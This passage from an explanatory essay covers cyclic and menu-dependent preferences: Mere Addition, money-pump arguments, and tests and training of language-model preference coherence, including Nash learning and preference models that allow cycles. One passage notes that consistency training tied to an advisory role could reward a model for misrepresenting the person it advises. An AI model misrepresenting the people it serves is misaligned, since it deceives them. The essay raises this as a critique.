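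The method also makes it hard to tell ties from gaps. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. But a model that couldn't rank the two outcomes might do the same. Slightly improving one outcome could distinguish these cases, since it would tip a model that was exactly indifferent but might not tip one with a gap.

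Combining a model's answers from many conversations can hide differences in its rankings between conversations. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes, from best to worst, as A, B, A+ in 60% of conversations and as A+, B, A in the rest. The combined answers show a stable ranking with A first, although the model has the reverse ranking in 40% of conversations. Other mixtures of rankings produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's Paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* presents a method for recovering the separate rankings from the combined data, and suggests that such mixtures may explain much of the apparent inconsistency.

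In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the details of the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They concluded that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated, though models given time to reason were less incoherent than those that weren't.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports more consistent results. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, made choices within four domains: religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The models also passed checks for transitivity. But the paper finds a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model may rank options consistently in a questionnaire without acting on that ranking.

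A utility function can also predict a model's preferences with high accuracy when those preferences contain a cycle. Suppose a model compares 20 items in all 190 pairs, and its answers fit one ranking except for a single three-way cycle among neighbouring items. The best utility function gets 189 pairs right, or 99.5%. If the cycle involves A, A+ and B, the pair it gets wrong could be the one that matters most to a population ethicist.

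Reasoning seems to improve consistency more on some tasks than on others. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned before answering. When choosing between gambles, the reasoning models tended to maximize expected winnings unless instructed otherwise, which produces consistent choices because money provides a scale. Questions about populations have no such agreed scale. Reasoning could also draw attention to different considerations in different comparisons, which may be why it made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts less transitive in the judging tests described earlier.

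Results from judging tasks also vary by model. In Jahan and colleagues' tests on long answers to questions, GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. These rates concern the models' judgments of quality, not their preferences between states of the world, so they don't directly contradict the rates below 1%. But they show that transitivity in one domain doesn't reliably predict transitivity in another.

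### Training models to satisfy the axioms

A developer could also deliberately make a model's preferences more transitive. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a way to do this without human labels. The developer generates artificial choice problems, records the model's answers, and calculates a penalty for inconsistency. The penalties are based on theorems that state exactly when some objective could explain a set of answers. There are separate penalties for probabilities (using de Finetti's theorem), choices between bundles of goods, and choices under uncertainty.

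The penalty for bundles uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys two apples and four oranges. It could have bought four apples and two oranges for $8, so its choice reveals a preference for the first bundle. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, it buys four apples and two oranges, though the first bundle would now cost $8. This reveals the opposite preference, so the two choices form a cycle.

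The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference excludes such cycles, however many choices they involve. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function that always increases with more goods explains them. To measure a violation, one can shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the cycle disappears. In this example they must shrink by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2. Andrews also requires suitable test problems, because this measure can miss violations when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

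These tests involve prices and budgets, but one could extend them to menus of separate outcomes. A model that chose A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A would incur a penalty whenever one batch of tests contained all three pairs. Any of the six strict orders would reduce the penalty to zero. Since the penalty doesn't depend on human judgements, it gives the developer no information about which of the three preferences to discard. Other training signals would determine which preference changed, or the model would make whichever change was easiest.

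Values that depend on the menu would also incur a penalty, even if they rank options consistently within every menu. Under the menu version of the quarter-weight rule, the best choice from {A, A+, B} is A+, but the best choice from {A+, B} is B. In a revealed-preference test, the first choice counts as a preference for A+ over B and the second as a preference for B over A+. To avoid the penalty, the model would have to ignore whether A was available, even though A's availability is relevant under the rule.

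Andrews suggests that a second model could search for problems that expose inconsistencies. This would help find careless mistakes, but it would also tend to find cases like Mere Addition, where people may have reasons for each judgement. Andrews also suggests giving the model one role in each batch of tests and requiring consistency only within that role. But if the role were to advise a person with comparative values, the training would reward the model for misrepresenting that person.

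This doesn't make the proposal a bad way to correct errors. Andrews stresses that a coherent model could still have terrible goals, and presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. He also notes that the choice of axioms matters and that weaker ones would allow an aversion to unknown probabilities, but the weaker axioms he names still assume that preferences are complete and transitive. If developers widely adopted such penalties, transitive preferences in later models would partly result from the training, so they would be weaker evidence that capable agents become coherent by themselves.

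A developer could avoid treating comparative values as errors by requiring consistency only within each menu. But a model that makes one choice from each menu can't violate that requirement, so the developer would also miss every careless mistake that shows up only across menus. To distinguish these mistakes from comparative values, the developer would need to specify which differences between menus are good reasons to choose differently.

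## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

Most coherence theorems assume transitivity, so they give a developer no independent reason to remove cycles. The usual argument for removing them is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable but that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. A job candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original offer again and $60 less.

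### A trader who makes one offer at a time

The same thing can happen with A, A+ and B. Suppose an agent holds a plan for A and can exchange it for another plan, because the second ten people have not been born. The agent compares plans in pairs by the quarter-weight rule. For each exchange, a trader takes 1 unit of welfare from each of the original ten people, or 10 in total.

| Offer | Exchange | Gain before the fee | Gain after the fee |
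|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for A+ | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | A+ for B | 200 | 190 |
| 3 | B for A | 125 | 115 |

Each exchange looks like an improvement to the agent, so it accepts all three. It ends with the plan it started with, except that the ten people are at 97 instead of 100. After ten rounds they would be at 70, their level in B, but without the other ten people that B includes.

This simple pump depends on several assumptions. The agent must still prefer each trade after paying the fee, so the fees here must total less than 50, the size of its weakest preference. The agent must also judge each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. Finally, it must ignore its past choices, so when it exchanges B for A, it doesn't consider that it had A for free two trades earlier. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists this last assumption as a requirement that preferences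 be coarse enough that past trades don't affect them.

Finally, the pump works only if the agent does not foresee the series of offers. This is a serious weakness because, as Gustafsson points out, losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent that knows the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. At offer 3, it would exchange B for A, ending with A and three fees paid. So at offer 2, it is in effect choosing between keeping A+ and ending up back at A, and it keeps A+. At offer 1, the choice is therefore between A and A+, so the agent trades once and stops. It has paid 10 units for a change that its rule values at 50, which is no loss by its own standards.

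### An agent that foresees every offer

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. An agent that reasons backward from the last offer then makes all three trades. But to reason this way, the agent has to predict that it would choose rationally even after an irrational choice. An agent that has made a mistake might well make another, and if it expects to make certain mistakes, it is rational to refuse the first offer.

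*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by putting the fee at the start. The agent begins with A and knows about all three offers. The offers come one at a time, and the series ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has A less a fee | It goes to offer 2, where it would take B | Accept, because A less a fee beats B by 115 |
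| 2 | It has B | It goes to offer 3, where it would take A+ | Accept, because B beats A+ by 200 |
| 3 | It has A+ | It keeps A | Accept, because A+ beats A by 50 |

The agent reasons through the table from the bottom up and pays at offer 1 to keep A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Any fee below 125 has the same result.

A longer series of offers can make the fee very large, if the agent's preferences stay the same at every price. The trader first offers A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then A+ for another cent less, and so on round the cycle until the last offer, A+ for one cent. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it accepts the first.

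In this pump, every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series, so the argument doesn't need to assume that an agent will choose rationally after making a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both offer 1 and offer 2. The agent would still be rational at offer 3 and would take A+. Knowing this, it should have taken B at offer 2, so refusing offer 2 was irrational. Therefore, if refusing offer 1 is rational, the agent will take B next. But it prefers A less the fee to B, so refusing offer 1 is irrational too.

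Gustafsson also assumes that the preferences stay the same throughout and still hold when a fee is charged. The agent must also ignore parts of the decision tree that it can no longer reach, a condition he calls Decision-Tree Separability. To conclude from the loss that the preferences are irrational, he adds two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a trader.

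The situation must be possible, though, and Gustafsson considers a reason to doubt that it is in the Mere Addition case. On one view of identity, a person could have come into existence only through the causal history that actually produced them. Different routes through the offers would then create different people, so the same ten people could not appear in both A+ and B. Gustafsson rejects this view, comparing it to the implausible claim that a given person could die in only one way.

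### Refusing the first trade and sticking to a plan

An obvious response is to refuse the first offer. Arif Ahmed defends a rule called self-regulation, which requires an agent to avoid, if it can, any option that may lead to a result it wouldn't choose from everything available. The agent wouldn't choose A minus a fee when A itself is available, so the rule requires it to refuse.

After refusing, the agent still prefers B at offer 2 to the A+ it would otherwise end up with, so it finishes with B, which it considers worse than the offer it turned down. Gustafsson therefore thinks the backward reasoning still rules out the refusal. Ahmed answers that the agent at least avoids exploitation. Gustafsson says this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational. That is fair, but avoiding exploitation is very relevant to anyone who worries that an AI system with such preferences will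 lose its resources.

Gustafsson also constructs a pump for agents that follow Ahmed's rule. Suppose a random draw gives the agent A, B or A+ with equal chances. After the draw, the trader will offer to exchange the outcome drawn for the one that beats it, less two fees: A+ for A, A for B, or B for A+. The agent will accept in each case, so before the draw it faces the same three prizes with the same chances, but two fees lower. If the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for one fee, the agent should agree. Refusing no longer helps, because the agent loses one fee if it agrees and two if it refuses. A defender of comparative values could question the step that compares the gambles as wholes, as with Huemer's three planets.

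Resolute choice, a response associated with Edward McClennen, means adopting a plan and sticking to it. The agent could plan to refuse every offer and would then keep A without paying anything. But at offer 3 it would have to keep A even though it prefers A+ by 50. Handfield notes that defending intransitivity against a pump almost certainly requires saying that agents should sometimes act against their preferences. A ranking with gaps, by contrast, needs only an extra rule for choosing between unranked options, such as keeping what one has.

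Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against one's overall preference. The plan made sense at the start because it led to something better than paying the fee. At offer 3, paying the fee is no longer an option, and the plan only prevents the agent from getting A+.

One could instead say that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants A+. But an agent that has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape the pump has conceded that it shouldn't have them. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He gives the same interpretation of the finding that people don't let traders pump them indefinitely, since people who revise their preferences seem to have learned to avoid cyclic ones.

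Or the agent might care about the plan itself, or about not paying for something it once had. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because it gives weight to a sunk cost. This is the weakest of his objections, because people often value keeping a commitment, and ruling this out requires a substantive view about what it is rational to care about. The LessWrong post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related complaint about how restrictive the formal assumptions are, without claiming that cyclic preferences are acceptable.

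Some pumps don't require backward reasoning. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss one by Tom Dougherty in which the agent starts with one unit of each outcome. In the running example, these could be plans for three planets. The agent exchanges an A for an A+, an A+ for a B, and a B for an A, paying a fee for the last exchange. It ends up with one of each again, minus the fee. The agent prefers to make each exchange whether or not it makes the others. The pump works only if the value of a plan for one planet doesn't depend on the plans for the others, and if accepting one offer doesn't affect how the agent responds to the next.

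### Does the agent ever face just two options?

Essentially comparative values allow a different reply. The pump relies on the agent's judgement that B is better than A+, made when those were the only two options. But an agent that foresees the offers knows it could also have A, and if betterness depends on the menu, the pairwise judgement may not apply.

The menu version of the quarter-weight rule counts the second ten people in full only if every option contains them. Whether the pump works against this rule depends on which options count as part of the menu at each offer.

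| Menu | Offer 3 | Offer 2 | Offer 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent could still reach | A+ (1050) beats A (1000) | A+ (1050) beats B (875) | A+ (1050) beats A less the fee (990) | A+, with no fee |
| Only the results the agent expects | A+ (1050) beats A (1000) | B (1400) beats A+ (1200) | A less the fee (990) beats B (875) | A less the fee |

The difference arises at offer 2. The agent could still keep A by refusing both remaining offers, but it knows that it won't. If A counts as an option even so, whether the second ten exist depends on what the agent does, and their welfare is weighted at a quarter. If A no longer counts as an option, the second ten will exist either way, and B is better.

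A defender of comparative values can use this to answer the money pump argument. The agent's payment looks irrational only because the agent could have kept A for free. But if keeping A was a real option, A belongs on the menu, and the judgement that the pump relies on doesn't apply. If keeping A wasn't a real option, the agent didn't pay for something it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson answers the second half by counting a plan as available if the agent could intentionally follow it. He says that the agent fails to keep A only because its preferences are cyclic. This explains why A is available, but not why an agent whose values depend on the available options should leave A out when it compares B with A+.

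He also discusses a case from Broome in which a person's preferences seem to depend on the menu. The person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options. Gustafsson suggests that the person really cares about not being a coward. If so, one can include cowardice, rather than the menu, in the outcome and construct a pump from any cycle that remains. This is harder to do for A, A+ and B, because whether the second ten people will exist whatever the agent does is itself a fact about the alternatives and can't be separated from them. As with other outcomes that include the menu, the dispute is then about whether it is rational to care about that fact.

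Handfield's point about acting against preferences doesn't affect this reply, because the agent that keeps A on the menu acts on its preferences at every offer. Its ranking of the full menu also contains an option that is no worse than any other, which Handfield thinks betterness needs to guide choice.

The reply fails if each menu really contains only two options. If each offer comes as a surprise after the previous alternative has disappeared, the menu version gives the same verdicts as the pairwise rule, and the agent pays all three fees. This doesn't show that the agent is irrational, because the trader knew more than it did, but the original ten people still end up at 97. The reply also fails if the agent always compares two outcomes as though nothing else were available, because its values then don't depend on the menu.

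It also fails if the agent's preferences cycle within one menu. An agent that holds all three judgements when choosing among A, A+ and B can't say that the presence of A changes how the other two compare. Every option is then worse than another, so Handfield's objection about choice-guidance applies even without a trader.

Some philosophers have tried to show the flaw in cyclic preferences without a series of trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that this approach faces objections parallel to those against the original money pump. The menu reply also applies readily, because cyclic pairwise preferences cause trouble in a three-way choice only if they still hold when all three options are available.

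### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

Even if no money pump proves that cyclic preferences are irrational, the threat of losses might still lead AI systems to get rid of them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a version of the coherence argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks. It claims that AGI won't be exploitable because developers will work so hard to make it competent. Bales thinks the argument fails, though a weaker version may survive.

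One gap is that the representation theorems assume continuity, an axiom for which nobody has found a true money pump. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, whether 10%, 0.1% or smaller. The agent isn't certain to lose anything, though its preferences may look strange. Bales suspects, unlike Thornley, that the exploitability argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour.

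The claim that AGI will avoid exploitation matters more for cycles. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive intense competition. He admits that this is only suggestive. A board has a limited agenda, and outsiders rarely choose what it votes on.

Bales's stronger argument weighs the benefits of immunity to a pump against its drawbacks. Immunity is useful only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the relevant goods. Few traders could offer an AI system a choice between populations. A trader who wants to take advantage of an agent can also usually lie to it, threaten it or rely on better information, and consistent preferences don't prevent any of these. Bales leaves open whether exploitation would be easier if an adversary could read an AI's source code.

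Removing a cycle also takes effort that developers could use to make the system better at something else. Satisfying the axioms over a detailed model of the world takes an impractical amount of computation, although approximations may be manageable.

Bales describes another problem that arises when an AI with cyclic preferences trains its successor. Suppose the AI holds all three judgements about A, A+ and B, and its successor ranks them A, B, A+ from best to worst. The successor will pay to swap A+ for A, although the original AI thinks A is worse. The original AI can therefore protect its successor from money pumps only by giving it a preference the original AI rejects. A developer who removes a cycle from a client's values creates a similar problem for the client.

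Bales also raises the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function. He concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AGI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. A system that trades all day therefore has good reason to have consistent preferences about money, but there is much less reason to expect consistent judgements about Mere Addition.

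### From conduct to betterness

A successful pump shows that acting on cyclic preferences can make things worse by the agent's own standards. The ten people at 97 are worse off than they were at 100, on any view about comparative value. That is a reason to refuse some trade in the series, but it doesn't show which one, since reversing any of the three judgements would stop the pump.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether the money pump also shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson argues in a later book that it does. But his conclusion is about preferences, while Temkin's cases are about betterness. Muñoz notes that the money pump is the leading argument for transitivity in economics and decision theory, where transitivity is a requirement on rational preferences, while in ethics the leading argument is that values don't change with context.

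Connecting preferences to betterness requires a premise such as "a rational and fully informed agent prefers whatever is better". If betterness formed a cycle, that agent's preferences would too, and a trader could money-pump the agent. Someone who accepts the premise and agrees that cyclic preferences are irrational can conclude that betterness has no cycles. A defender of cyclic betterness can instead reject the premise. On that view, the prospect of losing three fees is a reason to keep A when a trader offers A+, but it doesn't affect which of the two populations is better.

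## Choosing without a single utility function

Neither coherence theorems nor money pumps show which of the three judgements about A, A+ and B a person should give up. A developer could therefore try to build a system that acts directly on the comparisons, without turning them into a single score for each outcome. Such a system would still need a rule for choosing based on those comparisons.

The usual instruction is to choose the best option. If goodness is relative to a set of outcomes, that instruction is incomplete, because an outcome can be best relative to one set and not another. For example, the menu version of the quarter-weight rule counts the second ten people in full only if they exist in every option under consideration. When all three outcomes are available, there are several ways to complete the instruction.

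| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Choose the outcome that is best relative to the whole menu | A+ |
| Choose an outcome only if it is best relative to every set of available options that contains it | Nothing, because each outcome loses to another in a pair |
| Choose any outcome that is best relative to some set of two or more available options | All three |

Choosing relative to the whole menu is the natural reading, and it works if the values rank every menu consistently. But it requires judging the whole menu, which nobody can do for all the responses available to a language model. And a person who still holds all three judgements when A, A+ and B are all on the menu cannot rank them. Of the other two rules, the first is too strict to guide a choice and the second is too lax. A system that has only pairwise comparisons needs a rule that uses all of them at once.

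### A number for each pair of outcomes

Ordinary utility theory gives each outcome a number. The mathematician Germain Kreweras, in the 1960s, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in the 1980s, gave numbers to pairs of outcomes instead. In Fishburn's theory, φ(x, y) is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), a property called skew-symmetry. Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which makes the numbers add up to zero around any loop. Without that restriction, φ can represent a person who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For ten options, φ needs 45 numbers, compared with 10 for an ordinary utility function and 5,120 for one that scores each option separately in every menu.

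For the panel imagined earlier, φ can be the number of percentage points by which a majority exceeds 50%. Then φ(A, B) = 30, φ(B, A+) = 20 and φ(A+, A) = 10. To compare two lotteries p and q, one averages over the results of both, which makes the function bilinear:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y).

For instance, a coin toss between A and B scores ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 against A+, so the coin toss beats A+, although A alone would lose to A+.

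A lottery p is maximal if no alternative beats it on average, so φ(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists for any finite set of options. In a three-way cycle, the probability of each outcome is proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights are therefore 20 for A, 10 for B and 30 for A+, which gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. We can check this by comparing each outcome with the lottery.

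| Alternative | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/6) | Against A+ (1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| A+ | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Each outcome breaks even, so any mixture does too. A+ has the highest probability because it is the only outcome that beats A, and B, which beats A+, loses heavily to A. But the fitted scalar reward is highest for A, so a system that maximizes it always picks A.

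Duplicates also don't distort the lottery. When the list of responses contained three descriptions of A+, the fitted reward ranked B first. In the maximal lottery, the three descriptions share A+'s probability of 1/2, while A stays at 1/3 and B at 1/6.

But the probabilities depend on what φ measures. For one person who follows the quarter-weight rule, φ could be the rule's margins of 125, 200 and 50. The lottery then picks A with probability 8/15, A+ with 1/3 and B with 2/15. If φ records only which outcome wins each comparison, all three have probability 1/3. A designer has to decide whether φ should measure how many people agree, as the panel's shares do, or how much is at stake, as the rule's margins do. The function also can't distinguish a tie from a gap, since φ is zero in both cases.

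### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

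This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the response that people prefer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy if the other's policy stays the same. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy. If the only possible responses are recommending A, A+ or B, that policy is the maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a "von Neumann winner".

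Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium policy with reward maximization in an example with three types of people and three responses. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is evenly split on the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, response 1 gets the highest reward, and a strong optimizer always produces it. If they make up 36%, 32% and 32%, it always produces response 2. The equilibrium policy changes much less, from probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% for responses 1, 2 and 3 to 32%, 32% and 36%.

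Munos and colleagues think the equilibrium fits the diversity of people's preferences better. This is a good argument when different people disagree, since each group can claim a share of the responses. It is weaker for one person whose own judgements cycle, because that person's reasons for B, unlike a group of people who prefer B, have no claim to one response in six.

A preference model is also less sensitive to how often each pair appears in the data. The fitted reward ranked B first if A and B appeared together in less than a fifth of the comparisons. A preference model can still learn that 80% prefer A to B, given enough examples of that pair. If the pair never appears, the model's prediction is a guess based on other comparisons.

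In practice, Nash learning keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) gives the condition for an equilibrium with this penalty. Each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(w/τ), where w is the response's win rate against the policy itself and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model recommends each outcome equally often and τ is 0.1, the panel's equilibrium is about 44% A, 37% A+ and 20% B. The most common recommendation is then A, whereas without the penalty it is A+. The penalty, which developers use to keep training stable, can therefore change which outcome the system favours.

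Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward because the best reply changes as the policy changes. A learner that kept switching to the best reply to its latest policy would cycle from A to A+ to B and back to A without settling. Some methods avoid this by averaging all the policies reached during training, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead have the current policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that in a simplified setting the final policy converges to the penalized equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible stability problem in simple self-play, adds a stabilizing step, and proves that the final policy then converges with high probability.

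### Cheaper models of cyclic preferences

A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for each pair, so comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 runs. Its verdict can also change when the responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It turns each response into a list of numbers separately, so 100 responses take 100 runs. It then combines any two lists with a skew-symmetric formula, so swapping the responses only changes the sign of the result. If each list has two numbers, the log-odds that people prefer x to y are

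x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Two numbers per response are enough to reproduce the panel's cycle. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1.39) and A+ is (−0.61, −0.41), the formula gives log-odds of 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over A+ and 0.41 for A+ over A, which correspond to the panel's 80%, 70% and 60%. If the second number is the same for every response, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough lists, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses. On data they built to contain cycles, it predicted preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. It also did better than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

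Huang and colleagues point out that two numbers per outcome can't represent a cycle together with an outcome that beats all its members. Suppose a fourth outcome, D, contains the same twenty people as B, all at 110, and everyone judges it better than A, B and A+. With two numbers per outcome, each outcome is a point on a plane, and it beats any outcome that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the centre. A, B and A+ can form a cycle only if they surround the centre, so no half turn contains all three and D can't beat them all. Longer lists of numbers can represent D beating all three, but Huang and colleagues prove that for lists of any fixed length, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single outcome.

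Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding a scalar reward to the General Preference Model's formula, which matches the division of preferences into transitive and cyclic parts. D can have a high reward, while the original term represents the cycle among A, B and A+. Huang and colleagues tested the model on RewardBench 2, which asks reward models to pick the best of several responses. The table gives the average accuracy of the best version of each model.

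| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the next best model by 1.23 points in one case and 0.85 in the other. These are small gains on small language models, with about two and eight billion parameters. They are also hard to attribute to the hybrid's design, because removing parts of it improved accuracy in a larger version built on Llama. Removing a component that adjusts the cyclic term to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.37 points, and removing a limit on the size of its numbers raised it by 0.58. The two terms also do not separate cleanly. The theory requires the numbers in the cyclic term to average zero across responses, but in one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, so that term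 probably carried some of the ranking as well.

Huang and colleagues then used the hybrid to train a policy by self-play. With the preference model built on Gemma, the policy had a win rate of 46.8% on the benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% for one trained with the General Preference Model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate was 44.75%, corrected for answer length. Models from OpenAI's GPT family judged the answers, although Huang and colleagues also report checks against human judgements.

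The best of these policies came from a schedule that gives the cyclic term less weight than the transitive term. In round t, training multiplies the transitive term by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term has zero weight in round 1, and in round 3, the round used for the main comparison, the multipliers are 1.58 and 0.42. Applied to the panel, the round 3 multipliers would cut the predicted share who prefer A+ to A from 60% to 41%, so the cycle would disappear and A would beat both alternatives. The cycle would not return until round 12. Giving both terms full weight throughout lowered the AlpacaEval result by 1.75 points. The benchmarks therefore show that these methods can improve answers, but not that the policies respect cyclic judgements that a person endorses.

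### Objections to choosing by lottery

Suppose a government asks a system which population to aim for, and acts on the answer. A system that follows the maximal lottery will recommend B one time in six, although 80% of the panel think A is better. Many people would find it disturbing to settle such a serious question at random. Pásztor and colleagues object more generally that random policies can be undesirable where people need consistency and reliability.

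A defender can reply that before the draw, no alternative has a majority against the lottery, while any fixed recommendation leaves a majority who prefer something else. But once the lottery has picked A, 60% of the panel again prefer A+. In a game, randomizing protects a player from an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice, but a choice between populations has no such opponent. Each outcome also ties with the lottery, so the comparisons give no reason to run the lottery instead of choosing A. The case for randomizing is stronger when a system answers the same kind of question many times and little depends on any one answer.

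Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need to randomize. A leader policy gives a response, and a follower policy sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. If training includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the leader can always pick the response that does best in its worst comparison. In the running example, A's lowest share is 40%, A+'s is 30% and B's is 20%, so the leader picks A. The follower answers A with A+, A+ with B, and B with A. Someone who kept asking for an improvement would see all three outcomes in turn, which may help them think about the choice but doesn't determine which outcome to choose.

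Horwitz and colleagues point out that averages can also hide grave outcomes, since a policy that wins on average but occasionally produces a catastrophic response can look the same as one that never does. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to the worst results. In their experiments, this improved safety without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate. But a win rate can't fall below zero. If everyone thinks one response is slightly worse than the alternative and another is catastrophically worse, both lose every comparison, so no weighting of the results can tell them apart.

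Choosing by lottery is also unstable over a series of choices. If the system makes a new draw each time someone asks, successive recommendations will differ 61% of the time. An agent that acted on every draw would keep paying to change its plans, even if no trader were exploiting it. It could instead draw once and keep the result, but it would then have to refuse exchanges that are improvements by its own comparisons.

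Removing an option can reverse the choice between those that remain. With all three outcomes available, the lottery picks A+ three times as often as B. Without A, it always picks B. Someone with essentially comparative values may accept such a change, but here it results from pairwise judgements, not from anyone's view of the whole menu. A person who follows the menu version of the quarter-weight rule would always choose A+ from the full menu, while the lottery picks it only some of the time.

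The best win rate a policy can guarantee is exactly 50% on every menu, so the lottery removes any incentive to change the menu or to keep a good option available. Subtracting the value of the best option on each menu has the same effect.

Finally, the lottery overrides some of the judgements it is based on. It picks A+ more often than B, although 70% of the panel prefer B. Any method of choosing one of the three outcomes must sometimes pass over an outcome that beats the one it picks. Unlike a scalar reward, φ still contains all three judgements, so the system can follow each of them when only two outcomes are available, and a developer can see where they conflict. A developer who keeps only the trained policy and discards the preference model loses this advantage.

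### Making the objective uncertain

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function. His examples include systems that allocate medical resources, assess risk in criminal justice or control weapons. He starts from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six troubling implications. One of the six is the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof shows that avoiding all six would require a cycle of populations, each better than the next.

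Eckersley argues that a system could not escape the problem by learning its objective from people if what it learns is still a complete ranking. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the six implications into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept. Instead, he proposes that the objective itself should express uncertainty, and gives two ways to do this.

One option is to leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of any length, at least two judgements must become uncertain. A system comparing A, A+ and B can therefore remain certain of only one of its three pairwise judgements.

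| Judgement kept | Outcome ruled out | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | B | A or A+ |
| B is better than A+ | A+ | A or B |
| A+ is better than A | A | A+ or B |

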